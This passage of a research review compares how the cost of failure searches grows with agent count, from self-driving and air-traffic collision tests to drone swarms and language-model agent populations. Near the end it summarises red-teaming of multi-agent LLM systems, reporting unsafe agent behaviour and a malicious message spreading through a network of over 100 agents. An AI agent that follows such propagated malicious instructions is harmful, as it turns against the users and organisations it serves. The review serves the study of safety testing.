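Other methods choose a few cars and give them related tasks. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) records ordinary traffic, then uses a graph of how the cars influence one another to choose collaborators. It optimises important parts of their paths and replays them as a fixed script. *KG-ASG* (2026) assigns one car to cause the collision and others to support it, and allows only one car to collide with the vehicle under test. This limit makes clear which car the vehicle hit, but it excludes failures such as a pile-up in which two cars hit the vehicle at once.

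*Evaluation as Evolution* uses a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into realistic paths for all the cars in a scene. At each stage, the method pushes a few selected cars towards causing a collision. To select them, it simulates ordinary traffic and picks out cars that often come dangerously close to others. A language model then removes those that could not plausibly affect the vehicle under test. The selected cars can also form a chain, in which a distant car influences a nearer one and only the last car threatens the vehicle directly.

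In a test with a fixed limit on how much the method could steer, randomly chosen cars caused a collision in 29% of runs. Choosing cars by their risk groups alone raised this only to 31%, and adding the plausibility check raised it to 54%. The choice of cars can therefore greatly change the collision rate even when the number of cars stays the same. To isolate the effect of disturbing more cars, a tester has to keep the selection rule fixed.

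### Has anyone varied only the number of disturbed cars?

None of these experiments varied only the number of disturbed cars. Comparing *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) with *Evaluation as Evolution* doesn't isolate the effect of that number either, because the two used different simulators, traffic data and vehicles under test. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization*, which treats testing as a game between one attacker and one defender, reports collisions in 41% of scenes against learned driving policies. *Evaluation as Evolution* reports 60% with several disturbed cars in its main test. Within *Evaluation as Evolution*, changing only the vehicle under test lowered the collision rate from 51% to 26%, a bigger difference than the one between the two papers.

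*ScenePilot* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test. It varied the total number of cars, *n*, but kept the number of disturbed cars, *m*, at 1. The scene was again a left turn across traffic. With 30 or 50 ordinary cars added, the average collision rate across three driving policies was 0.91, compared with 0.89 without them, so the disturbed car remained about as dangerous in heavy traffic. However, it had already learned its behaviour in the original scene, so the test did not measure whether a new search would have needed more runs. Also, about nine runs in ten already ended in a collision without the extra cars, so adding them could not have made the first failure come much sooner.

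## What have air traffic experiments measured?

Katz and colleagues explain that cost and safety limit most flight tests of collision avoidance systems to a few scripted encounters in which the aircraft stay safely apart. The evidence on how the effort of searching for failures grows with the number of aircraft therefore comes from simulation.

### Stress tests of ACAS X

Lee and colleagues searched for near mid-air collisions in encounters with two aircraft and with three, the most they tested. Every aircraft carried the same ACAS X prototype.

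| | Two aircraft | Three aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Starting encounters searched | 100 | 100 |
| Runs per encounter | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Encounters with a failure | 18 | 25 |
| Total runs per failing encounter | 11,100 | 4,000 |

The last row suggests that failures are almost three times easier to find with three aircraft than with two, but more dangerous starting positions could explain the whole difference. The pairs started from positions drawn from the model of American radar data. The trios started evenly spaced on a circle and flew towards its centre, timed to meet there after about 40 seconds if none of them reacted.

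The last row also overstates the time to a first failure, because the search used its full budget on every encounter. In the 82 pairs where the search found no failure, either none was possible from that starting position or the search missed one.

A tester could also search over the starting positions. In *Testing Method for Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution Using Agent-Based Simulation and Multi-Objective Search*, Zou, Alexander and McDermid (2016) look for drone encounters that reveal faults and are likely to occur. They describe encounters pairwise, so the length of the description need not grow faster than the number of pairs of drones.

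Some failures among three aircraft resembled those among two, such as a sudden dive just before two aircraft passed each other, and the third aircraft typically made them worse. Other failures required all three aircraft. These included the contradictory coordination messages and a case in which one aircraft had little room to escape between another below it and a third closing in from above.

Changing the definition of failure affected the number of runs per failing encounter far more than adding the third aircraft did. Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters of two aircraft in which ACAS X fails but its predecessor TCAS does not. They searched 2,700 encounters with 3,000 paired runs each and found such failures in 10. That is 810,000 paired runs per failing encounter, 73 times the figure for ordinary failures, although this search also used a newer version of ACAS X. They found 22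 encounters in which TCAS fails but ACAS X does not.

Given the same computing time on a laptop, tree search found failures in more encounters as the time limit rose, while plain sampling found none. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) had reported a similar advantage for the first version of the method. The laptop comparison used only two aircraft, so it does not show whether the advantage grows or shrinks with more aircraft.

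Later tests replaced tree search with a neural network. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* (Lipkis, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested ACAS sXu, a version for small drones, and counted a failure when two drones came within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. It found that deep reinforcement learning did significantly better than tree search. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) reports that a learned policy made ACAS sXu fail 97% of the time.

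Once trained, such a policy needs about one run per failure, but the 97% excludes the training runs. It is also not comparable with the 18% for pairs of aircraft carrying ACAS X, because the drones, the avoidance software and the definition of failure were all different. The example that Lipkis and Agogino show has only two aircraft, so the gain from deep learning is not evidence about larger numbers of aircraft.

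Lipkis and Agogino also used a learned policy for importance sampling. They tested it on a runway problem with a known failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. Ten million sampled runs gave an estimate of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 2 × 10¹³ runs to be equally accurate. The problem is simple enough to have an exact formula, so the result is weak evidence about encounters of many aircraft.

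### Splitting with two aircraft, eight aircraft and dense traffic

Blom and Bakker studied their self-separating aircraft for iFly, a European research project. They compared plain Monte Carlo with splitting, which copies the runs that come closest to a collision, in three kinds of traffic. Two aircraft flew head-on from 320 kilometres apart. Eight aircraft started around a circle 320 kilometres wide, each heading for the opposite side. In dense traffic, eight aircraft flew through a box whose copies filled the sky. All the tests ran on the same two workstations, with 12 processors each:

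| Traffic | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Better for rare events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft | 28 million runs, 12 hours | 10 × 80,000 copies, 1 hour | Splitting |
| Eight aircraft | 14 million runs, 207 hours | 12 × 15,000 copies, 7.5 hours | Plain Monte Carlo |
| Dense traffic | 110,000 runs, 31 hours | 24 × 10,000 copies, 64 hours | Splitting |

The lowest probability that splitting estimated for two aircraft was 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Blom and Bakker calculate that plain Monte Carlo would need 70 billion runs to estimate it similarly well, which would take the two workstations about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years. Splitting took one hour. The 30,000-fold speed-up is therefore a projection, and it applies only to the rarest event. Plain Monte Carlo gave more detailed results for events that happen regularly.

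With eight aircraft, memory was the limiting factor. Plain Monte Carlo can discard each run when it ends, but splitting has to store the complete state of every copy in order to continue from it. That state included the flight plans the aircraft had received from one another. If every aircraft stores the plan of every other, a copy holds two plans for two aircraft, 56 for eight and 870 for thirty. With 15,000 copies at a time, splitting filled 40 gigabytes of memory on each workstation.

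The comparison also favours plain Monte Carlo, which had 28 times as much computing time. In 7.5 hours it would have completed only about 500,000 runs. Blom and Bakker point out that a tester can always add plain runs, but memory limits the number of copies. Repeating the splitting more times takes no extra memory, and averaging the results would reduce the random error.

Small sets of copies work poorly if failures depend on rare equipment faults. Among 15,000 copies, an average of only 0.75 start with a given aircraft's receiver out of order, so almost half of all repetitions start with no such copy. Only about one repetition in 67 would start with a copy in which the shared radio frequency is overloaded.

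For two aircraft, Blom and Bakker used a variant of splitting that avoids this problem. Their model has around 10¹¹⁰ discrete states, which record details such as which equipment is working. The variant groups these states into a few categories and keeps about 10,000 copies in each, so rare faults always appear. They had not yet extended it to more than two aircraft, so they used ordinary splitting for the other tests. Because the method changed between the two-aircraft and eight-aircraft tests, the results do not show that splitting in general loses its advantage as aircraft are added.

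Extending the variant could itself cause exponential growth. If each aircraft's equipment and the shared radio system can each be either working or faulty, two aircraft have 2³ = 8 combinations, eight have 512, and thirty have about two billion. At 10,000 copies per combination, eight aircraft would need about five million copies. Considering at most two faults at once would reduce the number of combinations to 46 for eight aircraft and 497 for thirty.

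Blom and Bakker studied more reliable equipment in the eight-aircraft test without running another 207 hours of simulation. They sorted the rare events from the original 14 million plain runs by cause, then gave those caused by equipment faults a hundredth of their original weight to imitate equipment a hundred times as reliable.

In dense traffic, splitting reached event frequencies about 50 times lower than plain Monte Carlo did. Splitting had about twice as much computing time, so its advantage at equal time was roughly 25-fold. Both this test and the encounter where plain Monte Carlo did better used ordinary splitting with eight simulated aircraft.

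### How the cost of a run grows

In the plain runs, those with four times as many aircraft took about 34 times as long to compute. The average time rose from 1.5 milliseconds per run (12 hours for 28 million runs) to 53 milliseconds (207 hours for 14 million runs). In a second pair of tests, in which the pilots reacted twice as fast, the ratio was about 32.

Two measurements are too few to identify the kind of growth, because a power law and an exponential can each pass exactly through both. With *n* aircraft, the time per run in milliseconds could be

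0.26 × *n*^2.55 or 0.47 × 1.80ⁿ.

The formulas agree for two and eight aircraft, but predict very different times for larger numbers:

| Aircraft, *n* | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 milliseconds | 1.5 milliseconds |
| 8 | 53 milliseconds | 53 milliseconds |
| 16 | 0.3 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 30 | 1.6 seconds | 6.4 hours |

The power law is more plausible because a run simulates only one combination of choices at each time step, so the number of possible combinations does not affect how long it takes. The number of pairs rises from 1 to 28 between two aircraft and eight, which accounts for most of the increase if the simulator spends most of its time on pairs. The rest may come from the avoidance software, which has more conflicts to resolve and may have to plan each route several times.

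Computing time also depends on how dense the traffic is. In dense traffic, a plain run with eight simulated aircraft took about one second, 19 times as long as a run of the eight-aircraft encounter. Both runs covered similar simulated time, 20 minutes in dense traffic and about 21 minutes to fly across the circle, but in dense traffic the software also has to keep aircraft clear of the copies of aircraft in neighbouring boxes. When Blom and Bakker doubled the density, still with eight aircraft, the time per copy in splitting rose another five- to ninefold. A formula fitted only to the number of aircraft could therefore be badly wrong for thirty aircraft in dense traffic.

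This increase outweighs the benefit of having more pairs that might fail. Eight aircraft form 28 times as many pairs as two, but each run takes 34 times as much computing time. If every pair were equally risky, plain sampling would take about 20% more computing time to find a first failure among eight aircraft than among two.

The researchers' own time grew much less than the computing time. Testing all the settings that Blom and Bakker tried kept the workstations busy for one day with two aircraft, 12 days with eight aircraft, and 18 days in dense traffic. Preparing the tests and evaluating the results took roughly 10, 12 and 18 days, respectively.

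### Thirty aircraft with one, two or five disturbed

Guo, Brittain and Wei (2023), in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, kept the number of aircraft at thirty and varied how many the search disturbed. The thirty airliners must stay on two crossing routes. Every 12 seconds, each disturbed aircraft slows down, speeds up or keeps its speed. The others follow a separation system that Brittain and Wei had developed earlier with deep reinforcement learning, which also changes only their speeds.

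All the disturbed aircraft share one neural network. During training, Guo and colleagues assigned the roles at random so that the network could not memorise which aircraft it controlled. A disturbed aircraft earns the full reward when another aircraft is less than 3 nautical miles away, and a smaller reward when the distance is between 3 and 10 nautical miles. Unlike the reward in the ACAS X tests, this one has no penalty for unlikely behaviour, so it encourages the network to find failures whether or not real pilots would be likely to cause them.

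Guo and colleagues compared this network with random speed changes over 200 runs, and counted how many aircraft came into conflict with another:

| Disturbed aircraft | Failed aircraft per run, learned | Failed aircraft per run, random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 | 1.02 |

The advantage of learning almost disappears with five disturbed aircraft because the learned policy becomes less effective. It produced about two failed aircraft per disturbed aircraft when one or two were disturbed, but only 1.06 when five were. Random changes also became slightly less effective, producing 1.20, 1.06 and 1.04 with one, two and five disturbed aircraft.

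A disturbed aircraft's flight ends at its first conflict, and each conflict counts as two failed aircraft, so each disturbed aircraft can normally account for at most two failures directly. The learned policy came close to this limit with one disturbed aircraft, achieving 1.84 failures out of 2, but achieved only 5.13 out of 10 with five.

A second set of tests suggests that this drop may have little to do with the number five. In these tests, up to ten other aircraft received no information about the traffic around them and simply held their speed. Such aircraft cause many conflicts without any help from the search. With one disturbed aircraft and ten that had lost communication, 8.09 aircraft failed per run, but 6.29 of these were in conflicts that did not involve the disturbed aircraft. The next table leaves out such conflicts and counts only failures in which at least one disturbed aircraft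 took part. In each cell, the first figure is for the learned policy and the second for random changes:

| Aircraft without communication | 1 disturbed | 2 disturbed | 5 disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.84 / 1.03 | 3.55 / 1.91 | 5.13 / 4.93 |
| 1 | 1.81 / 1.09 | 1.99 / 2.11 | 8.06 / 4.59 |
| 2 | 1.80 / 0.99 | 3.60 / 1.84 | 8.33 / 4.66 |
| 5 | 1.80 / 1.12 | 3.60 / 2.06 | 6.78 / 4.76 |
| 10 | 1.80 / 1.09 | 3.46 / 1.94 | 8.46 / 4.45 |

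In thirteen of the fifteen settings, the learned policy caused 1.4 to 2 times as many of these failures as random changes did. It had no advantage in the setting with five disturbed aircraft and full communication, or in the setting with two disturbed aircraft and one that had lost communication. Losing communication made no consistent difference.

Lost communication is unlikely to explain these exceptions. With five disturbed aircraft, conflicts rose from 5.13 to 8.06 when one aircraft had no communication, but few of the extra conflicts involved that aircraft. With two disturbed aircraft, the same change came with a drop from 3.55 to 1.99. If Guo and colleagues trained a separate policy for each setting, two unlucky training runs would produce this pattern. They report only one figure per setting, so testing this explanation would require repeating the training.

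Even without the exceptions, the learned policy caused somewhat fewer failures per disturbed aircraft when it controlled five (between 1.4 and 1.7) than when it controlled one or two (about 1.8). This could be because coordinating more aircraft is harder to learn, or because the disturbed aircraft sometimes get in each other's way.

The number of failed aircraft per run differs from the number of runs needed to find the first failure. With one disturbed aircraft and full communication, random changes caused a conflict involving that aircraft in about half of all runs, so finding the first conflict took about two runs on average. If the disturbed aircraft act roughly independently, that average falls to about 1.4 runs with two of them and to almost one with five. The learned policy needs about one run in every case. By this measure, learning saved at most about one run, and training the network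 presumably took far more runs than that.

Failures were this common partly because the test counts mild events as failures. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) distinguishes a loss of separation, in which aircraft come closer than the required minimum, from a much more severe near mid-air collision. Three nautical miles is about 36 times the horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision in the ACAS X tests.

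The test also provides little evidence about exponential growth in the search space, because five disturbed aircraft with three options each have only 243 possible combinations of disturbances per step. A new aircraft enters the sector every four to six minutes, so probably far fewer than thirty are there at once, and the five disturbed aircraft may rarely meet.

Guo and colleagues also searched for failures without disturbing individual aircraft. They varied the minimum and maximum speed for all thirty, while every aircraft followed the separation system. In the worst case found, 5.40 aircraft failed per run, slightly more than with five learned adversaries and full communication. Random choices of the two limits produced at most 2.60 failures per run. A narrow range of speeds may leave the system too little room to keep aircraft apart. The search would still have only two numbers to choose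 if the tester added more aircraft.

When the search chose the minimum speed, the number of disturbed aircraft and their actions, the worst case rose to 7.00 failed aircraft per run, compared with 4.80 when all three were chosen at random.

### Later work

In a later study, *Emergent Behaviour of Trajectory Based Operations Under Very High En-route Traffic Demand*, Blom and Bakker again tested eight-aircraft encounters and dense traffic, but moved the avoidance software from the aircraft to air traffic control. The ground-based version was less safe than the airborne one. Blom and Bakker also report that the airborne version showed no sudden change in behaviour even at extremely high traffic levels, so its aircraft seem to have stayed below the critical density at which chain reactions of avoidance manoeuvres become uncontrollable.

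Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues (2021), in *Close proximity and collision risk assessment of drones and urban air mobility*, applied splitting to drones and air taxis over an area of 24 by 16 kilometres south of Paris. Customer demand determines how many aircraft are in the air. They combined splitting with a separate treatment of region-wide faults, such as the loss of satellite navigation, so that they did not have to rely on a few copies containing such a fault by chance. Adding aircraft increases the number of faults in individual aircraft but not the number of region-wide faults.

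Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, used splitting to estimate the probability that two self-driving cars collide when they move into the same lane from opposite sides. Other vehicles drive around them, but the estimate covers only collisions between these two cars, so the study doesn't extend the comparison to more agents.

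Studies of learned separation systems have used larger fleets, but mainly to build and evaluate the systems. *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (2023) simulated 100 aircraft and varied the share that could receive information about other aircraft and the share equipped with the system. Varying two shares takes the same number of runs for any fleet size, but it finds only failures that occur often enough in ordinary behaviour to appear in those runs.

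In mixed fleets, the number of simulations needed to find failures may also grow with the number of different systems. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) simulated drones from different companies over Dallas. A learned policy was safer alongside a rule-based one than alongside another learned policy, so testing each company's system by itself is not enough. Ten different systems form 55 pairings, counting each system with itself, and a failure that needs three different systems could occur in any of 120 trios.

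## What have tests of drone swarms and language-model populations measured?

Guo and colleagues kept thirty aircraft in the simulation and varied how many of them the search disturbed. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, instead varied the size of the swarm, testing 5, 10 and 15 drones. Their search tool, SwarmFuzz, disturbs only one drone per run.

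### One disturbed drone in a growing swarm

Each drone in such a swarm steers by the positions the others broadcast. SwarmFuzz makes one drone misjudge its own position by 5 or 10 metres, and the others adjust their courses in response. A run counts as a failure if another drone hits something or gets stuck. Collisions that the disturbed drone causes directly do not count. Without a disturbance, no mission ended in a collision.

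The search has to choose one drone to disturb and another that might fail as a result. A swarm of *n* drones has *n*(*n* − 1) such pairs, which is 20 for five drones, 90 for ten and 210 for fifteen. This growth is only quadratic because the search disturbs only one drone. If each drone could be left alone or disturbed in one of two ways, there would be 243 combinations for five drones and about 14 million for fifteen.

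Yao and colleagues built two versions of the search. The ranking version simulates one undisturbed mission, estimates from it how strongly each drone influences the others, and tries the most promising pairs first. The checking version simulates how every pair reacts to a disturbance before it searches further. They ran 100 missions per setting with two published swarm control programs, Vicsek and Olfati-Saber. The table shows the share of missions in which the search found a failure:

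| Control program | Search | Position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | Ranking | 5 m | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| Vicsek | Ranking | 10 m | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| Vicsek | Checking | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek | Checking | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber | Checking | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber | Checking | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

Larger swarms failed more often in every row. Yao and colleagues attribute this to higher density, since the drones start within the same 50-metre range regardless of swarm size.

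The increase is slower than the growth in pairs. If every pair had the same independent chance of producing a failure, as in the pairwise failure model, the 21% in the first row would rise to 65% with ten drones and 92% with fifteen. If each drone added the same chance instead, it would rise to 38% and 51%, which is close to the measured 36% and 54%. This fits the Vicsek missions, where the drones hit only a single obstacle and never each other, so each extra drone adds one possible collision. The per-drone calculation fits the second row less well, predicting 74% and 87%.

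The ranking version also misses more failures in larger swarms. With the smaller position error, it found failures in 7 fewer missions per hundred than the checking version in swarms of five drones, and in 29 fewer in swarms of fifteen. It found no failures in the Olfati-Saber swarms, because most of the pairs it chose could not lead to one.

### How long the search took

For the Vicsek swarms, the ranking version used the following number of runs:

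| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs to choose from | 20 | 90 | 210 |
| Runs per mission, 5 m error | 6.3 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Runs per mission, 10 m error | 6.9 | 9.9 | 13.5 |
| Runs per failure found, 5 m error | 30 | 26 | 23 |
| Runs per failure found, 10 m error | 14 | 17 | 18 |

The number of pairs grew more than tenfold between five drones and fifteen, but the number of runs only doubled. The last two rows, which divide the runs by the success rate, hardly change with swarm size. They assume that the averages include missions in which the search found nothing. This seems likely, because a fully random search averaged 19.5 runs, close to its limit of 20, and found failures in only 8% of missions. However, the limit applied to each pair. If the averages are also per pair, missions in which the search tried several pairs took more runs than the averages indicate.

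The search took roughly 13 minutes for five drones and 25 for fifteen, at about two minutes per run. Yao and colleagues use the same two minutes for every swarm size, so these times leave out any increase in how long a run takes as drones are added.

They measured the benefit of ranking only for five drones, with a 10-metre error:

| Choice of pair | Other settings | Missions with a failure | Runs per failure found |
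|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | Guided search | 49% | 14 |
| Random | Guided search | 5% | 135 |
| Ranked | Random | 12% | 165 |
| Random | Random | 8% | 244 |

Ranking made a guided search about ten times as successful, but it made little difference when the search chose its other settings at random, and that difference (12% versus 8%) could be chance. With fifteen drones, there are 210 pairs to choose from instead of 20, so a good ranking could help more, but the pairs are also harder to rank well.

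The checking version took 4.2 times as long as the ranking version on average. That is less than one might expect from the number of pairs, perhaps because a run that disturbs one drone shows how all the others react. The number of runs needed to check every pair can then grow in proportion to *n* instead of *n*².

### Jams among hundreds of drones

Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures*, simulated much larger swarms but did not search for failures. The drones arrange themselves into a picture, such as a star, while some radio messages are lost and some drones drop out without warning. The noise in each drone's movements and the message loss are random, so this is random testing, as in plain Monte Carlo.

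To keep the drones apart, a safety rule limits each drone's move at each time step to the area closer to it than to any neighbour, minus a margin for noise. Horaira proved that drones cannot collide as long as every drone has a permitted move. In a dense jam, a drone may have no permitted move, and it then makes the least bad move available.

Two drones overlapped in 5 of 21,088 runs. Four of those runs were jams in swarms of 150 or 300 drones. The fifth had 34 drones, the standard number in the study, but four times the usual noise. All the overlaps were less than 1% of a drone's diameter.

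The overall rate of one in 4,200 is therefore weak evidence about a swarm of 300. Horaira ran only 24 simulations per configuration at that size. Even if none of the 24 had an overlap, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate would be 12%.

A tester who simulates only small swarms could miss these jams for two reasons. The jams may be very rare in small swarms, in which case more runs would eventually produce one. Or they may need more drones than the test contains, in which case no number of runs would be enough. Horaira kept the density constant by enlarging the area in proportion to the number of drones, but this does not solve the problem because drones can still crowd together in one part of the area.

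In the run with 34 drones, stronger noise made the safety rule break down, which suggests that a tester can expose the weakness without simulating 300 drones. The run doesn't show how often the weakness would cause overlaps among 300. A tester can also count how often drones run out of permitted moves. This happened thousands of times in the large jams, so splitting could use the count to measure how close a run is to failure.

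All the experiments together took about five hours on eight processor cores. Each run took roughly two and a half seconds of processor time, short enough to make tens of thousands of runs practical. But communication grows quickly with the size of the swarm. The average drone receives messages from 10 others in a swarm of 20 and from 37 in a swarm of 300, and each message has an entry for every position in the picture. The whole swarm receives about 4,000 entries per time step with 20 drones and 3.3 million with 300. This growth is about as steep as that of computing time in Blom and Bakker's air traffic simulations.

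### What a run costs with language models

Communication matters even more when the agents are language models, because a model has to process every token it reads. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) counts the messages that agents receive. Over *R* rounds, *n* agents receive *Rn*(*n* − 1) messages if each agent reads all the others, so the total grows quadratically with *n*. If each agent reads only *c* others, the total is at most *Rnc*, which grows linearly with *n* for a fixed *c*.

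Suppose each agent writes one message of 200 tokens per round for ten rounds, and reads each message from the others once. An agent then writes 2,000 tokens in total and reads 2,000 from every agent it listens to. Counting both, a run takes:

| Agents, *n* | Each reads four others | Everyone reads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
| 10 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 30 | 300,000 | 1.8 million |
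| 100 | 1 million | 20 million |
| 300 | 3 million | 180 million |

The figure for five agents is realistic. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per job for systems in which five agents review code. Between 29% and 38% of those tokens were context for agents that did not act on it.

If the agents reread the whole conversation in every round, they read 5.5 times as many tokens in this example, and thirty agents that all read each other need about 9.6 million tokens. The conversation may also become too long. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) points out that an agent can take in only as many messages as its model can process at once. A model with room for 100,000 tokens can hold 500 of these messages, which is the full ten-round history of 50 agents.

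Agents can use far fewer tokens if they communicate selectively. In *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), agents that learned when to communicate used 112,000 tokens on a set of test questions, compared with 97,000 for a single agent and between 471,000 and 2.71 million for other multi-agent methods. But a tester who removes links between agents to reduce token use changes the system under test, and may miss failures that spread through those links.

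The number of messages does not always grow with the number of agents, either. In *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents*, Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues (2025) simulated rescue teams of two to five agents, with three runs per setting. On the easiest map, the number of conversations fell slightly, from 73 with two agents to 61 with five, because larger teams finished sooner. On the hardest map, it rose only from 25 to 31. Larger teams also failed less often at their task. On the hardest map, two agents rescued an average of 21 of the 35 victims before time ran out, while five rescued them all.

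Finding a first failure can take no more tokens in total even when each run uses more. Suppose that every agent reads what every other agent writes, and that any two agents can cause a failure with probability one in 100,000 per run. With five agents, the first failure takes about 10,000 runs and 500 million tokens. With thirty, it takes about 230 runs and 415 million tokens, because the drop in runs roughly offsets the rise in tokens per run. If only one particular pair can fail, the search takes 100,000 runs at either size, and the total rises from 5 billion tokens to 180 billion.

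### Cheap stand-ins for language models

A failure search may need thousands of runs, but even far fewer can require more computing than researchers have. *The Energy Society* (2026), which simulates agents that compete or cooperate for the energy they need to stay active, reports that computing resources limited the number of agents, rounds and repeat runs.

*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) calculates the price of a simulation as the number of model calls times the price per call. The running time is the number of calls times the seconds per call, divided by the number of calls that run at once. Two of the paper's examples use 500,000 calls. At one second per call and ten calls at once, a run of that size takes about 14 hours. Running more calls at once would shorten that time but not lower the price.

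Some researchers therefore replace the language model with something that needs less computation. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) does this for a market simulation in which one run covers 102 days and takes 203,100 model calls, 692 million input tokens and 93 minutes. The replacement is a small neural network that took 28 minutes to train on a consumer graphics card. A repeat run with this network takes about two minutes and no language-model calls. At these rates, 2,000 runs would take about 129 days with the language model and less than three days with the small network.

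The stand-in also gives the same result whenever the simulator uses the same seed, so a tester can replay failing runs to find out which disturbances caused them. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) instead makes runs repeatable by storing the language model's decisions. Storing decisions works less well for a search, because a new disturbance can lead to situations that have no stored decision.

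That paper used stand-ins for language models to reproduce eight published simulations for a few dollars in total, and predicts how the stand-ins' error changes with the number of agents. But it measures that error in the large-scale behaviour of the population, while a failure may depend on a single unusual decision. Suppose a language model gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 calls and its stand-in never does. The averages would look almost the same, yet a run with 203,100 calls would contain about 20 dangerous replies with the real model and none with the stand-in. A tester should at least repeat any failure found with a stand-in using the real model, although this does not reveal failures the stand-in missed.

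Training a stand-in can also take many language-model calls. *APS* (2026) simulates how opinions change in large populations. In one of its comparisons, a stand-in learned from a complete language-model run with one million agents, which took 8 million calls, and then simulated ten million agents. A tester who switches to a different language model or prompt generally has to collect new data and train the stand-in again. *APS* also describes TopoSim, a simulator for up to 5,000 agents that reduces calls by having one representative answer for a whole group. This hides any failure that begins when one member behaves differently from the rest.

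In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) replaced the language model with a simple rule because several hundred runs with the model would have cost too much. They also extended their simulations from 5 agents to as many as 100,000.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) uses simplified agents that make no model calls. It varies the number of agents per role, *n*, from 250 to 64,000, with 100 runs per setting, and measures how far the population strays from its predicted average behaviour. This deviation shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, from 0.083 to 0.005 in the slower-changing of two settings. If a failure were defined as a deviation of more than 0.1, the threshold would be only slightly above the typical deviation with 250 agents per role but 20 times the typical deviation with 64,000,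 so random testing would almost never find a failure in the larger population. By contrast, failures that any single agent can cause become more common as the number of agents grows.

### Searches for failures among a hundred agents

*Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) searches for failures in a society of 100 language-model agents with roles such as finance, food and music. In each round, the program selects one or more agents at random, and another language model writes a difficult scenario for them. Several language-model judges then score how safely each agent behaved. In two of the three versions of the search, the model that writes the scenarios is also given information about which earlier ones led to unsafe behaviour.

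Each experiment had 100 scenarios. Between 7% and 96% of them had at least one unsafe agent, depending on the models and the search method, so a first failure took between one and about 14 scenarios on average. Using earlier results to guide the search usually raised the share of scenarios with an unsafe agent. But in one pair of experiments with Claude 3.7 as the model under test, one way of using earlier results lowered the share from 47% to 27%, while the other raised it to 66%.

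The society has 100 agents, but only a few meet in any one scenario. A sample of 50 scenarios contained 156 agents, or about three per scenario, so for failure search *n* is about 3 in a typical run. Having 100 agents gives the search more groups to choose from but does not increase the computation needed for each run.

In every experiment, scenarios with several agents exposed unsafe behaviour more often than those with one. This does not prove that interaction made the agents less safe, because a scenario counts as a failure if any of its agents misbehaves. In one experiment, 5.8% of the agents misbehaved. If three agents each misbehaved independently at that rate, about 16% of scenarios would fail. To find out whether interaction matters, a tester could run each agent by itself on its part of a failing scenario.

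Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a deliberate search for failures in a larger group of agents that interact all the time. According to copilot-autogent's blog post *What Red-Teaming Misses When Agents Talk to Each Other*, the network was a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, and four of the successful kinds of attack cannot appear when a tester examines one agent alone. Microsoft reports that leading models were nearly immune to malicious instructions in an earlier simulated marketplace, but that even GPT-5 struggled in the network, where a single malicious message could spread. The two tests used different environments and models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the number of agents.

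Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. They recommend testing in stages, with simulations and deliberate attempts to cause failures. One of the risks they describe could shorten the search for failures. Agents built on similar models may all fail on the same input, so a tester could find the shared weakness by examining a single agent.

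No study in the following table both varied the number of agents and searched for failures, so none reports how the cost of a search depends on that number:

| Study | Agents | Varied the number? | Searched for failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almutairi and colleagues | 2 to 5 | Yes | No, observed teamwork |
| *Kaleidoscopic Teaming* | About 3 per run, from a pool of 100 | Compared one agent with several | Yes |
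| Microsoft Research | More than 100 | No | Yes, on a live platform |
| Helm and colleagues | 5 to 100,000 | Yes | No, tested monitoring |
| *Verification Allocation* | 250 to 64,000 per role | Yes | No, observed average behaviour |
| *APS* | Up to 10 million | Yes | No, observed opinions |

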